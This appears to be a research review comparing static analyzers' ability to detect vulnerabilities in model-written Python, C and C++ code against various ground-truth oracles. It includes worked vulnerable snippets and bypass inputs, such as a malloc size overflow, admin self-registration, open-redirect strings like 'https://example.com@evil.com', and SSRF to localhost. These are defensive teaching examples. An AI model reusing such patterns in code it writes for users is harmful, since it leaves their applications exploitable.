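The table combines the two analyzers' results, but the paper also reports how many working programs each flagged. On RiskyPy they flagged the same 189 programs by DeepSeek and the same 139 by Qwen2.5-72B. On SecEvalPlus they differed on one program across all three models. Running the second tool adds almost nothing when both search for the same patterns, and according to Lunghi and colleagues, Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common ones in these tasks: `eval`, `pickle`, XML parsing and commands sent to a shell.

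On BaxBench, by contrast, Semgrep flagged all 57 of DeepSeek's flagged applications, and Bandit flagged only two. Bandit's recall there is at most 2 out of 68, or 3%.

That figure is hard to reconcile with a later experiment in the same paper, which used Bandit's reports to repair BaxBench applications. Nearly every application stopped working because the repairs changed the required network address. Bandit presumably reported the address in that experiment, yet its measured flags hardly include such alerts. If they did, Bandit would flag most applications, secure and insecure alike, so its recall would be much higher and J would still be close to zero.

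### How far to trust the labels

RiskyPy's oracle is the weakest of the three. Lunghi and colleagues recruited two experts, with eight and seven years of experience, to check it. The experts agreed on only 33 of the 50 programs they labelled (kappa = 0.361). One expert called 30 programs secure and the other called 17. The first was more lenient in 15 of their 17 disagreements.

On these 50 programs, the base rate would be 40% by the first expert's labels and 66% by the second's. The judge's labels matched the first expert's on 74% of the programs and the second's on 72%, slightly more often than the experts' labels matched each other (66%). The judge gave the same label as both experts on 28 of the 33 programs where they agreed, and matched each expert about equally often on the other 17. Its standard therefore falls between theirs. In RiskyPy's own validation, the judge's verdicts on whether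 programs work matched the majority of three experts on 25 of 30 programs (83%).

Random mistakes by the judge would make the analyzers look worse at distinguishing secure programs from insecure ones than they are. Suppose the judge mislabels 27% of programs, its average rate of disagreement with the experts, and its errors are unrelated to the flags. When about half of the programs are insecure, such errors multiply J by one minus twice the error rate, here 0.46. A measured J of 0.10 would then correspond to a true value of about 0.22, which is what Firouzi and Ghafari found for Semgrep using human labels. But the judge's errors may not be random. If it also tends to label any program that uses `eval` or `pickle` as insecure, it will agree with the analyzers too often, and the true J could be lower than the measured one.

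BaxBench's expert-written exploits can miss vulnerabilities. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which generates tests and exploits automatically, reports that its exploits match or outperform the experts' on the same tasks. Some applications that the experts' exploits failed to break are therefore probably insecure, and some of Semgrep's 35 apparent false alarms on DeepSeek's code may be correct.

But better exploits would raise Semgrep's J only if they succeeded mainly on flagged applications. For J to reach 0.2, about 15 of the 35 flagged applications that the current exploits failed to break would have to be vulnerable, and none of the 63 unflagged ones. That seems unlikely if most of the flags concern a network address.

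### Small samples and untuned rules

These counts again include repeated attempts at the same tasks, so the effective sample is smaller than they suggest. DeepSeek's 166 working BaxBench applications come from at most 84 tasks. A 95% confidence interval for J would run from about −0.18 to 0.11 if all 166 were independent, and from about −0.29 to 0.22 if the three runs mostly repeat each other. The wider interval barely includes Firouzi and Ghafari's result for Semgrep. BaxBench is therefore good evidence against a J of 0.5, but it can't rule out one of 0.2. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's row is nearly useless, since only 12 of its 84 applications worked and only four of those withstood the exploits.

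The evidence from SecEvalPlus is firmer. The analyzers' recall was about 5%, and J can never exceed recall, so they could not have separated secure from insecure programs well on these tasks, however few false alarms they raised.

Restricting the comparison to working programs leaves out much of the weaker models' code. The programs that remain may come from the easier tasks.

The results also depend on which rules the analyzers use. Lunghi and colleagues didn't tune Semgrep or Bandit to the tasks, and removing the network-address rule would reduce false alarms on BaxBench. They left out CodeQL because they needed a tool fast enough to run after every line in their guidance experiments, and they acknowledge that an analyzer with more precise data-flow tracing might change the results. Their figures are therefore evidence about two pattern-based tools with default-style settings, run on single-file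 Python programs.

### Other tests of the analyzers

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides another set of tasks that could be used for the same comparison. Its 119 tasks span five languages and 31 CWEs, and each comes with functional tests, security tests, a secure solution and at least one insecure solution. The security tests measure whatever reveals the weakness, such as running time for a program that an attacker could stall, or invalid memory access for a C program. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) uses these tests instead of an analyzer because an alert can't show that a weakness has any effect when the program runs.

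Peng and colleagues show how an analyzer can fail, though they don't report any analyzer's recall on their tasks. One CodeQL rule looks for programs that check a web address by searching for text inside it, a check that attackers can often get around. The rule flagged two insecure versions of a function, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Peng and colleagues also reran the analyzer that Bhatt and colleagues had used to collect 1,916 vulnerable code samples for CyberSecEval, and it flagged only 562 of them again because many were incomplete fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies.

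Bandit's recall was low in a small manual check, though higher than on SecEvalPlus. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, examined programs by Mistral-7B, a small model they had modified with SVEN, which trains models on vulnerable and repaired code. They report sampling 44 programs, but the published counts add up to 42, half of them insecure. The last column is again calculated.

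| Detector | Insecure programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Bearer, another static analyzer | 9 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 20 | 18 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3-70B as judge | 21 | 21 | 0.00 |

Both of CodeQL's alerts were correct, but it missed 19 of the 21 insecure programs. Adding it to Semgrep and Bandit in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment might therefore not have raised recall much. The two language models flagged almost everything. One of Qwen's alerts concerned sensitive data in a log, although the program did no logging. Both models are older than RiskyPy's judge, but the result shows why a judge needs checking against human labels. By contrast, *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a small judge model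 clearly outperformed static analyzers on a collection of labelled code, but that judge is part of the method the paper proposes.

When Dai and colleagues ran the analyzers on GPT-4o's solutions to 1,140 general Python tasks, CodeQL flagged 1% of the solutions, Bandit 25% and Bearer 36%.

Dai and colleagues' main example of a CodeQL miss is debatable. The program runs `subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])` without checking the script for malicious commands, which they classify as command injection. But the task was to run a backup script that the user provides, so a more lenient reviewer could say that the program does what the task asked and that CodeQL was right not to flag it.

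## What do the analyzers find in model-written C and C++?

Two 2026 studies ran static analyzers on C and C++ code written by language models. In one, the analyzers flagged model-written programs no more often overall than human-written ones, although runtime checks found errors in the model-written programs more than three times as often. In the other, the analyzers missed 88 of 90 vulnerabilities that a solver had proved to exist.

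Neither study gives a recall figure that can be compared with the 4% to 94% that Lunghi and colleagues measured on Python. The C++ study doesn't match alerts to errors program by program, and the solver's proofs include overflows that an attacker might not be able to trigger.

### Model and human code under the same analyzers

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, collected 8,918 model-written and human-written C++ solutions to 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 each attempted every task three times, with a prompt that didn't mention security. Contest judges had accepted the human solutions, up to two per task, before AI coding assistants were widely available.

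The researchers ran two free analyzers, Cppcheck and clang-tidy, on every program. They also compiled each program with runtime checks for memory errors and undefined arithmetic, then ran it on the contest's public tests. The runtime figures below are shares of the programs that compiled.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2,238 | 2,496 | 2,489 | 1,695 |
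| Cppcheck raises an alert | 45.6% | 33.7% | 36.5% | 45.1% |
| clang-tidy raises an alert | 27.7% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 59.2% |
| Runtime violation | 8.6% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 2.6% |

Runtime checks found violations in 9.3% of all model-written programs and 2.6% of human ones, whereas the clang-tidy figures alone would suggest that human code is by far the least safe. Both percentages are low partly because about a third of the tasks have no public tests, so nothing can trigger a violation. Among programs that ran on at least one test, the shares are 15.5% for model-written code and 4.3% for human code.

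Most of the alerts have little to do with security. Cppcheck's alerts usually carry a CWE number, but the common ones are CWE-398 (poor code quality) and CWE-563 (an unused variable). Clang-tidy was set to include rules that recommend newer C++ constructs, which may partly explain why it flagged so many of the older human-written programs. The study therefore tested general-purpose analyzers with broad settings, and using only security rules might have given a different result.

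Alerts also depend heavily on program length. In a regression on 4,961 of the programs, the odds of a Cppcheck alert rose about 6.7-fold for each standard deviation of length. For programs of equal length, the odds were lower for model-written code than for human code (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.81). Cppcheck also flagged fewer model-written programs in the full sample before any adjustment (38% against 45%, an odds ratio of about 0.76), although Mahmud and colleagues describe the lower odds as a reversal that appears once they control for length.

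Mahmud and colleagues don't report how many programs had both an alert and a runtime violation. Cppcheck flagged 2,769 model-written programs and the runtime checks found violations in 614, so the flagged programs could include all 614 or none of them. The study shows that alert rates are a poor guide to which group of programs is safer, but it doesn't report recall or precision for either analyzer.

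### How large is the gap between models and humans?

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because contest judges had already accepted the human programs, while the model-written ones are unfiltered. A program that fails its tests is more likely to contain a memory or arithmetic error. When Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for the task and the share of tests each program passed, the odds ratio for a runtime violation fell from about 4 to 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

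The order reverses among programs that pass every test: 1.8% of the model-written programs have a runtime violation, compared with 3.6% of the human-written ones. This comparison is biased toward the models, since they probably solved mostly easier tasks, which offer fewer opportunities for such errors. Still, it suggests that rejecting code that fails tests would remove many of the models' excess violations.

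A runtime violation also isn't necessarily a vulnerability. The most common kind in the model-written code was signed integer overflow, which in a contest program usually just produces a wrong answer. One Gemma program calculated `4 * n * (n + 1)` with 32-bit integers, which overflows once `n` reaches 23,170. The runtime checks detected the overflow in 30 of 50 tests, but neither Cppcheck nor clang-tidy raised an alert.

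### Two oracles that rarely agree

Mahmud and colleagues also used formal proof to decide whether code was vulnerable. Their solver-based tool, ESBMC, checks for errors such as out-of-bounds accesses and follows each loop for only a limited number of iterations.

ESBMC and the runtime checks mostly flagged different programs. ESBMC alone flagged 1,160, and the runtime checks alone flagged 537. Going by the published totals, both flagged about 120, or 7% of the programs flagged by either.

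ESBMC's recall would be about 18% if the runtime checks were treated as ground truth, and the runtime checks' recall would be about 9% if ESBMC were. Researchers use both methods as ground truth when evaluating other tools, although recall this low would make a static analyzer look nearly useless.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods cover different inputs. In another Gemma program, ESBMC reported that the expression `n - 1` overflows when `n` is −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer. No public test uses that value. Contest tasks normally limit their inputs, but those limits appear only in the task description, so ESBMC searches every possible value of `n`.

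Other disagreements come from the limits of ESBMC. It returned a clean verdict on the `4 * n * (n + 1)` program. An earlier version of the paper says this is because ESBMC's overflow check covers only unsigned arithmetic, but the same check caught the signed overflow in `n - 1`, so the reason is unclear. ESBMC also cannot parse many C++ programs, so it never flags them.

The paper's answer to the main question changed between versions, from favouring the human programmers to slightly favouring the models. In the earlier version, ESBMC failed to parse 56.5% of the programs. Among those on which it reached a conclusion, it found violations in 19% of the human programs and 26% to 37% of the model-written ones, depending on the model. In the current version, ESBMC fails to parse 26.0% of the programs, and it finds violations in 60.1% of the human programs and 56.9% of the model-written ones.

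An analyzer's measured accuracy on this code would therefore depend heavily on which oracle is used, and even on the oracle's settings. Counting a program as insecure if either method flags it would catch more errors, but it would also include overflows that occur only on inputs the task rules out.

### An overflow in a memory allocation

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, also used a solver. They prompted seven models for security-sensitive code and checked the resulting 3,500 programs with COBALT, which combines code patterns with Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic formulas. COBALT reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs. They compared COBALT with other analyzers on an earlier set of 250 programs by five models, 87 in C and 163 in Python.

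COBALT flagged 162 of the 250. For 90 of these, Z3 produced a specific number that triggers the fault, which Blain and Noiseux count as a formal proof of exploitability. The other analyzers flagged very little:

| Analyzer | Programs checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | All 250 | 16 |
| Bandit | 163 in Python | 5 |
| Semgrep or Bandit | All 250 | 19 (7.6%) |
| Cppcheck | 87 in C | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 in C | 0 |
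| FlawFinder | 87 in C | 4 |
| CodeQL | The 90 with a proof | 0 |

The analyzers missed the proven fault in all 90 programs where Z3 had found one. They flagged only two of these programs, and in both Semgrep reported the use of `strcat`, a risky function for joining strings, rather than the overflow.

The typical fault is in the line `int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for `n` integers. One of the prompts asks for a function that reads `n` integers from a file. A simple version, written here for illustration, looks like this:

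```c
int *read_ints(int fd, uint32_t n) {
    int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    if (buf == NULL) return NULL;
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        read(fd, &buf[i], sizeof(int));
    return buf;
}
```

An integer takes four bytes. On a 32-bit machine, sizes are 32-bit numbers, so they wrap around to zero at 2³². If `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4. The function reserves four bytes, enough for one integer, and then tries to store more than a billion. The second integer lands outside the reserved memory. An attacker who chose both `n` and the contents of the file could overwrite whatever the program keeps there. Rejecting any `n` greater than `SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)` before the multiplication prevents this.

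A pattern rule could easily match this line, but the line is ordinary C and usually harmless. The Clang compiler once had an experimental checker, MallocOverflow, for lines like it. Nagy (2024), in *[clang] [llvm] [analyzer] Delete `alpha.security.MallocOverflow` (PR #103059)*, proposed removing it because it was too noisy to be useful. The checker looked at the syntax and used rough guesses, such as treating a variable as probably small enough if the code compared it with something anywhere other than in a loop condition. Another participant, vabridgers (2024), reported so many false positives that developers switched the checker off.

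Taint analysis avoids most of that noise by tracking where `n` comes from. In the same discussion, Dergachev (2024) recommended either this approach or a coding convention that gives programmers a clear alternative. The release note in LLVM's *[clang] 340be6c* (2024) directs users to a taint-based checker instead.

CodeQL has a taint rule for the same fault, *Overflow in uncontrolled allocation size*. According to GitHub's documentation, it raises an alert when a size comes from user input with no apparent limit and is multiplied by a `sizeof` expression. In the documentation's example, the number comes from an environment variable. In `read_ints`, `n` is a parameter. If the model wrote only this function, nothing in the program shows where the value of `n` comes from, so the rule has no source to trace and raises no alert.

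Another CodeQL rule, *Multiplication result converted to larger type*, doesn't need a taint source. It covers products of two non-constant integers that the program then converts to a larger type. It could apply to `malloc(width * height)`, where the product of two 32-bit numbers can wrap even on a 64-bit machine. It doesn't cover `n * sizeof(int)`, because `sizeof(int)` is a constant.

### Did the analyzers really miss 88 vulnerabilities?

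Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, and the comparison uses the verdicts of their tool, COBALT, as ground truth. They report "detection rates" of 64.8% for COBALT and 6.4% for Semgrep, but these are only the shares of programs that each tool flagged. A tool that flagged every program would score 100%. They don't report independent labels for the 250 programs, so COBALT's false-positive rate is unknown.

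COBALT's proofs also establish less than the word "proof" suggests. COBALT first uses code patterns to find multiplications without an overflow check, then uses Z3 to check whether any 32-bit `n` makes the wrapped product smaller than `n`. For four-byte integers, such an `n` always exists, whatever the rest of the program does. The pattern match alone therefore determines which of these programs count as vulnerable.

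That fact applies to 32-bit machines. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, `sizeof(int)` is a 64-bit number, so C converts `n` to 64 bits before multiplying. With `n` at 2³⁰ + 1, `read_ints` requests about 4.3 billion bytes, which is the correct amount, and no 32-bit unsigned `n` can make the product wrap. If `n` were signed, a negative value would become a size too large for `malloc` to allocate. Blain and Noiseux ran CodeQL on a 64-bit machine, where it is reasonable not to flag this function.

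Even on a 32-bit machine, the overflow matters only if someone can make `n` that large. If an application only calls `read_ints` with 20, there is no vulnerability, even though COBALT's proof is still valid. Suppose an attacker controls the size in 10 of the 90 programs, and a taint-based analyzer flags exactly those 10. Its recall would be 100% for overflows an attacker can reach, but 11% if all 90 programs count as vulnerable, as they do for COBALT.

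CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs, so changing the standard can't give it a good score, but it does change what the zero means. CodeQL may have been right every time if none of the programs contains an untrusted source, but it missed real vulnerabilities if some do. Blain and Noiseux don't report how many of the programs let an attacker choose the size, or how many of the C programs compiled, which also affects what CodeQL can analyze.

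Blain and Noiseux tested seven findings by running the code, and six produced the expected fault. These tests are better evidence than the solver's output, but the researchers chose the seven findings and wrote the programs that supplied the dangerous values. Two of the six, a SQL injection and a weak password hash, are not memory errors. Another was a request for too much memory, which the runtime checker stopped before anything was overwritten.

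The 90 proofs also include 22 for Python programs. The `malloc` fault can't explain these, because Python's built-in integers don't wrap around. Blain and Noiseux describe only how they encode integer overflow, so it is unclear what Z3 proved about the Python programs.

Their claim that this overflow is "structurally undetectable" by existing methods is too strong. Existing analyzers have checks for it, and the difficulty is deciding which multiplications are worth an alert. The extended CodeQL rule set that they ran includes a taint rule for it. Microsoft documents a warning, C26831, for allocation sizes that may have overflowed, and notes that it sometimes fails to recognise checks that prevent the overflow. The C coding standard from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) lists another such check in the commercial analyzer CodeSonar.

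CodeQL's rule has probably caught the fault in other model-written code. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, asked ten older models for C and C++ programs and ran the same extended rule set on them. CodeQL reported CWE-190, integer overflow, 16 times and CWE-789, excessive memory allocation, almost as often, mostly in the same sets of programs. GitHub tags its allocation rule with exactly these two CWE numbers, so that rule probably raised most of these alerts. Many of the prompts asked for a complete program that reads its own input, which gives the rule a source to trace. Shahid and colleagues didn't check whether the alerts were correct, so their study gives no recall or precision.

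Semgrep and Bandit still miss most of the vulnerable programs when all 90 disputed proofs are left out. Of the other 72 programs, which COBALT flagged by pattern alone, the two analyzers together flagged 9 (12.5%). Across the whole set, they flagged 11 of the 162 programs that COBALT classified as vulnerable (7%) and 8 of the other 88 (9%), for a J of −0.02. Some of those 8 alerts may be correct, since COBALT searches for only a few kinds of weakness.

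## Which weaknesses are missed, and what causes false alarms?

Static analyzers work best on weaknesses that show in a line or two, such as a password written into the source code. They usually miss vulnerabilities caused by a forgotten check, and often miss those caused by a check that doesn't work. False alarms tend to arise when code matches a dangerous pattern but is harmless for some other reason, such as a check elsewhere or the purpose of the program.

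### Static scans and penetration tests on the same backends

*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, examined 75 web backends. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, wrote 25 each. Khan ran Bandit and Semgrep on all 75 backends and removed the false alarms by hand. Khan then tested the running backends with a fuzzer, which sends large numbers of valid and malformed requests. Finally, Khan read the code of 30 backends and attacked them, choosing for each task the three with the fewest automated findings and the three with the most.

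| Task | Static findings, false alarms removed (75 backends) | Fuzzing findings (75 backends) | Manual findings (30 backends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and registration | 12 | 47 | 11 |
| Access control by role | 52 | 16 | 14 |
| File upload | 21 | 29 | 7 |
| Payments | 11 | 41 | 7 |
| Webhooks (automatic messages between servers) | 11 | 28 | 6 |
| Total | 107 | 161 | 45 |

The static findings were mostly about configuration, and 40 of the 107 were hard-coded credentials. The fuzzer's findings included 70 requests that crashed the backends' code and 24 valid requests that the backends wrongly rejected, though few people would call those rejections vulnerabilities. The manual tests found 45 flaws across 22 of the 30 backends, and 21 of them were rated high severity. Some flaws let a visitor become an administrator, and one let a customer pay for the same order twice.

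The totals for access control can be misleading. It accounted for nearly half of the static findings, but more than three-quarters of those were credentials in the source code, not errors in the access rules. The fuzzer found little because only an administrator could create accounts, so it could never log in.

Khan didn't match the findings one by one, and the 30 backends were extreme cases, so the study doesn't provide a recall figure. It does report that Bandit and Semgrep raised no alert about several kinds of serious flaw that the manual tests found.

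All three methods ranked the models in the same order, with DeepSeek's code the worst and Gemini's the best. But DeepSeek also wrote more code, averaging 7.6 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) per backend, compared with Gemini's 4.2. The fuzzer had slightly more findings per endpoint in Gemini's code than in DeepSeek's, about 0.41 compared with 0.35.

### Missing checks and faulty logic

One of DeepSeek's backends let any visitor register as an administrator. This is a shortened version of the code that Khan published:

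```python
class UserBase(BaseModel):
    username: str
    role: UserRole

class UserCreate(UserBase):
    password: str

@app.post("/users/")
async def create_user(user: UserCreate, db: Session = Depends(get_db)):
    db.add(User(username=user.username, role=user.role))
```

`UserCreate` describes what a visitor may send when registering. It inherits the `role` field from `UserBase`, so a visitor can add `"role": "admin"` to the request. The framework accepts "admin" as a valid role, and the function saves it.

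As in the repaired `find_customer` function, the flaw is a missing check on who may choose a role. A rule could flag every registration form with a `role` field, but it would also flag forms that only administrators can use. DeepSeek's backends also repeatedly let users open other people's records.

Other flaws depend on timing. A webhook backend by Gemini was supposed to process each event once:

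```python
result = await db.execute(select(events).where(events.c.event_id == event_id))
if result.first():
    return {"status": "already_processed"}
await db.execute(insert(events).values(event_id=event_id))
await db.commit()
```

If two copies of a request arrive together, both can search the database before either has saved the event, find nothing, and continue. The same mistake in GPT-5.2's payment code caused the double charge. A uniqueness constraint in the database would prevent the duplicate event, but it might be in another file, so you can't tell from this code alone whether the program is safe.

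Code can also run two correct steps in the wrong order. One GPT-5.2 backend read and validated the whole request before it checked the user's key. Khan crashed it by sending a 500-megabyte request without a valid key.

### A hostname check that doesn't work

An open redirect lets an attacker create a link that begins at a trusted site and sends the visitor to a malicious one. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a redirect function that GPT-4o repeatedly offered as secure and that neither CodeQL nor Semgrep flagged. It used a pattern to restrict redirects to example.com but never checked the hostname that Python's address parser had extracted. Here is a minimal function with the same flaw, written for illustration:

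```python
@app.route("/go")
def go():
    url = request.args.get("url", "")
    if re.match(r"https://example\.com", url):
        return redirect(url)
    return "Invalid address", 400
```

The address `https://example.com@evil.com` matches the pattern because it begins with `https://example.com`. But in a web address, the text between the slashes and an `@` is a username, and the hostname comes after the `@`, so the browser connects to evil.com.

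Comparing `urlparse(url).hostname` with `"example.com"` would stop this attack, because the parser returns `evil.com`. But `https://evil.com\@example.com` would pass that check, because Python's parser returns `example.com`. Browsers treat the backslash as a slash and go to evil.com.

To get this right, an analyzer must determine which addresses the pattern accepts and how a browser will interpret them. A simpler taint rule either counts any check as a safeguard and misses this flaw, or counts none and raises false alarms on programs that check the hostname properly. Firouzi and Ghafari don't explain why the two tools raised no alert on GPT-4o's version. When they mentioned "open redirect risks" or "percent-encoding bypasses" to GPT-4o, it found and fixed the remaining flaws.

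OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a program decodes an address after checking it. If the pattern above also rejected any address containing `@`, an attacker could write `https://example.com%40evil.com`, where `%40` encodes `@`. The address would pass the check, and decoding would then restore the `@`. OpenAI cites a related vulnerability in Express, a widely used JavaScript framework, where malformed addresses could get past common lists of permitted sites.

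File uploads have the same problem. A backend written by GPT-5.2 accepted only certain file types, but it relied on the type declared by the visitor's browser. Khan was able to upload a Windows program by leaving out the declaration. *Security of LLM-generated Code* examined 567 Python snippets by seven older models and found that upload checks covered at most the file's extension and name, never its contents.

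### Untrusted data that the rules don't trace

Some misses are simpler to fix. In one of DeepSeek's webhook backends, a visitor supplied an address and the server sent a request to it:

```python
@app.post("/webhook/register")
async def register_webhook(payload: WebhookPayload):
    response = requests.post(payload.target_url, json={"test": "ping"})
    return {"status": response.status_code}
```

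Khan made the server contact its own database, which outsiders can't normally reach, by submitting `http://localhost:5432`. This flaw is an ordinary path from a source to a sink with no check in between, so a taint rule that listed `payload` as a source and `requests.post` as a sink could catch it. CodeQL has a rule for this weakness. Khan attributes such misses to the analyzers' lack of context, but Bandit doesn't trace data at all, and Semgrep's rules may not have listed this source or sink.

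Sometimes the source isn't in the code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* presents this function by IBM's watsonx as vulnerable to command injection (shortened here):

```python
def ping_url(url):
    pong = os.system("ping " + url)
```

Yet in the paper's results, CodeQL found no command injection in any of watsonx's 81 snippets. This is probably because nothing in the snippet calls the function, so CodeQL had no source to trace, as with `read_ints`. Bandit has a rule that flags any call that runs text as a command, wherever the text comes from.

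The snippets came from prompts targeting 12 weakness types, and CodeQL found no instance of six of them. GPT-4o then searched for those six:

| Weakness type | Reported by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Poorly protected credentials (CWE-522) | 210 |
| Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) | 130 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 51 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 20 |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 16 |
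| Wrong file permissions (CWE-732) | 9 |

CodeQL had no query for three of the six weaknesses, probably those involving credentials, uploads and authentication. It does cover SQL injection, so it is more surprising that it found none. But some of GPT-4o's reports are doubtful. The paper's discussion of the 51 SQL injections includes code that uses query parameters and lacks only additional input checks. Most reviewers would consider that code safe.

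By contrast, CodeQL reported 381 cases of exposed sensitive information. More than two-thirds of them involved a single setting, the debug mode of the Flask web framework, which is easy to detect with a pattern.

### Causes of false alarms

About a third of the alerts in Khan's study were false (roughly 55 of 162, calculated from the published rates). For example, some payment backends used Python's ordinary random-number generator to simulate whether a payment succeeded. Bandit flags that generator because an attacker may be able to predict its output. Predictable output would be serious for a password-reset code, but it doesn't matter for a simulated payment.

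Of the remaining alerts, 33 concern the network binding, which a backend in a container usually needs. If those are also false, the share of false alarms rises from 34% to 54%.

Other alerts are false because the rule doesn't recognise a safeguard. Semgrep flagged queries built with SQLAlchemy, a Python database library, although the library passed the values separately as parameters. *ZeroFalse* (2025) points to another cause: analyzers often assume that a program can take every path through its code. Consider this illustration:

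```python
limit = 10
value = "fixed text" if limit > 5 else param
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + value + "'")
```

The visitor's text, `param`, never reaches the query because `limit` is always 10. An analyzer that treats both branches as possible will report a SQL injection.

The best breakdown of what causes false alarms comes from a study of human-written Java. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 project versions with known vulnerabilities. They reviewed 50 false alarms from each of the ten rules that raised the most.

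| Main cause of the false alarm | Share of 500 |
|---|---|
| The rule misses a safeguard or a limit on the path | 36.6% |
| The code runs in a harmless context, such as a test | 29.4% |
| The rule treats trusted data as untrusted | 27.6% |
| The rule models concurrency imprecisely | 5.0% |
| The rule models the dangerous operation imprecisely | 1.4% |

In one typical case, a program turned a filename into a full path and checked that the path was inside a permitted directory before opening the file. CodeQL still reported that a user could choose which file to open.

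These shares weight the ten rules equally, so they don't reflect the mix of alerts a developer would see. One rule, about user input in log files, produced 60% of the false alarms but made up only a tenth of the sample. Many causes are specific to one project. When Sajadi and colleagues changed the rules to stop flagging the harmless patterns they had found, this removed 82% of the reviewed false alarms but only 16% of all the alerts from the ten rules.

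### Is model-written code harder to analyze than human code?

There is no good evidence that it is, but the available datasets don't allow a like-for-like comparison.

Analyzers also do badly on human-written vulnerabilities. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested versions of CodeQL, Semgrep and Meta's Infer on 20,000 cases from open-source C and C++ projects, half of them vulnerable and half fixed. They measured how often a randomly chosen vulnerable case received more alerts than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the tools scored between 0.495 and 0.526.

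They summarise recall and precision by their harmonic mean, F1, which ranged from 0.066 for one version of Infer to 0.478 for Semgrep. When half of the cases are vulnerable and the alerts are nearly uninformative, precision is close to 50%, so these scores correspond to a recall of roughly 4% and 46%. On model-written Python, Firouzi and Ghafari measured a recall of 34% for CodeQL and 54% for Semgrep, while Lunghi and colleagues' results for Semgrep and Bandit together ranged from 4% to 94%.

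The test on human-written code is harder in one way, because it compares vulnerable code with its fixed version. A fix often changes only a few lines, so an alert about anything else in the same file appears both before and after it. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, one version of CodeQL flagged the same overflow check in the vulnerable and fixed code, although the actual fix was to reject an empty header. Studies of model-written code mostly compare different programs, which gives an analyzer more differences to detect.

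Detection rates also depend on which vulnerabilities are tested. Developers may already have fixed the flaws that analyzers report, leaving harder-to-detect ones in public records. But researchers who test models choose tasks that elicit well-known weaknesses, and analyzers have rules for many of these.

Code size can help or hinder analysis. A short function written by a model is easy to parse but may have no caller, as with `ping_url`. Large projects contain the callers, but the analyzer may not process all the code. In Tang and colleagues' study, Semgrep reported success on every run, although 79% of the cases had warnings about parsing errors or timeouts.

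*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found low accuracy in other languages too. Semgrep and SonarQube, another analyzer, scored below both large and small language models on human-written Python, Java and JavaScript. Even the best model had an F1 of only about 0.20 on Python and 0.27 on Java. But the labels are rough because the researchers counted every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, including any changed for another reason.

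A fair test would use the same tasks and the same oracle for people and models, and would match alerts to flaws in each program. Mahmud and colleagues did the first two in their C++ study but did not match alerts to flaws.

### Should a security review start from static results?

In March 2026, OpenAI explained why Codex Security, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, doesn't start from a static analyzer's report. OpenAI worries that the alerts would draw the agent toward places the analyzer had already searched. The alerts also depend on assumptions about which data is trusted and which safeguards work, so the agent might confirm or dismiss them without investigating further. OpenAI adds that a report would make it harder to tell what the agent had found by itself, which matters more to OpenAI's developers than to its users.

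Codex Security instead starts with the code and a description of the likely threats, then tries to reproduce suspected vulnerabilities in an isolated environment. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* says this work has led to 14 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. That is good evidence that the agent finds real flaws, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

The closest thing to a reply from an analyzer's developers came a month later in Semgrep (2026), which cites OpenAI's post and calls the traditional approach to static analysis "obsolete", but still says models should use Semgrep's analysis engine as a tool. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an agent that can call an analyzer when needed doesn't have to start from a list of alerts. OpenAI's *FAQ* also says that Codex Security complements static analysis rather than replacing it.

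OpenAI gains sales if customers believe that an agent can find what analyzers miss, and Semgrep gains sales if they believe that the agent needs Semgrep's paid engine. Semgrep had also just received a cybersecurity grant from OpenAI. Investors take the competition seriously. Shares in the software company JFrog fell nearly 25% on the day Anthropic released a similar product, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

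Khan's results give OpenAI's first concern some support, because the manual tests found serious flaws where the static tools had raised no alert. But they don't show that an agent would search less thoroughly if it saw the alerts.

Leaving the analyzer out also carries a risk. Veracode, which also sells static analysis, warns in *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST* that a model may assume another part of the program makes a database query safe, and so miss a SQL injection that a rule would catch. Models can also raise too many alarms. Security Boulevard's *Are There IDORs Lurking in Your Code?* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 95% to 100% for models looking for SQL injection, though newer models may do better.

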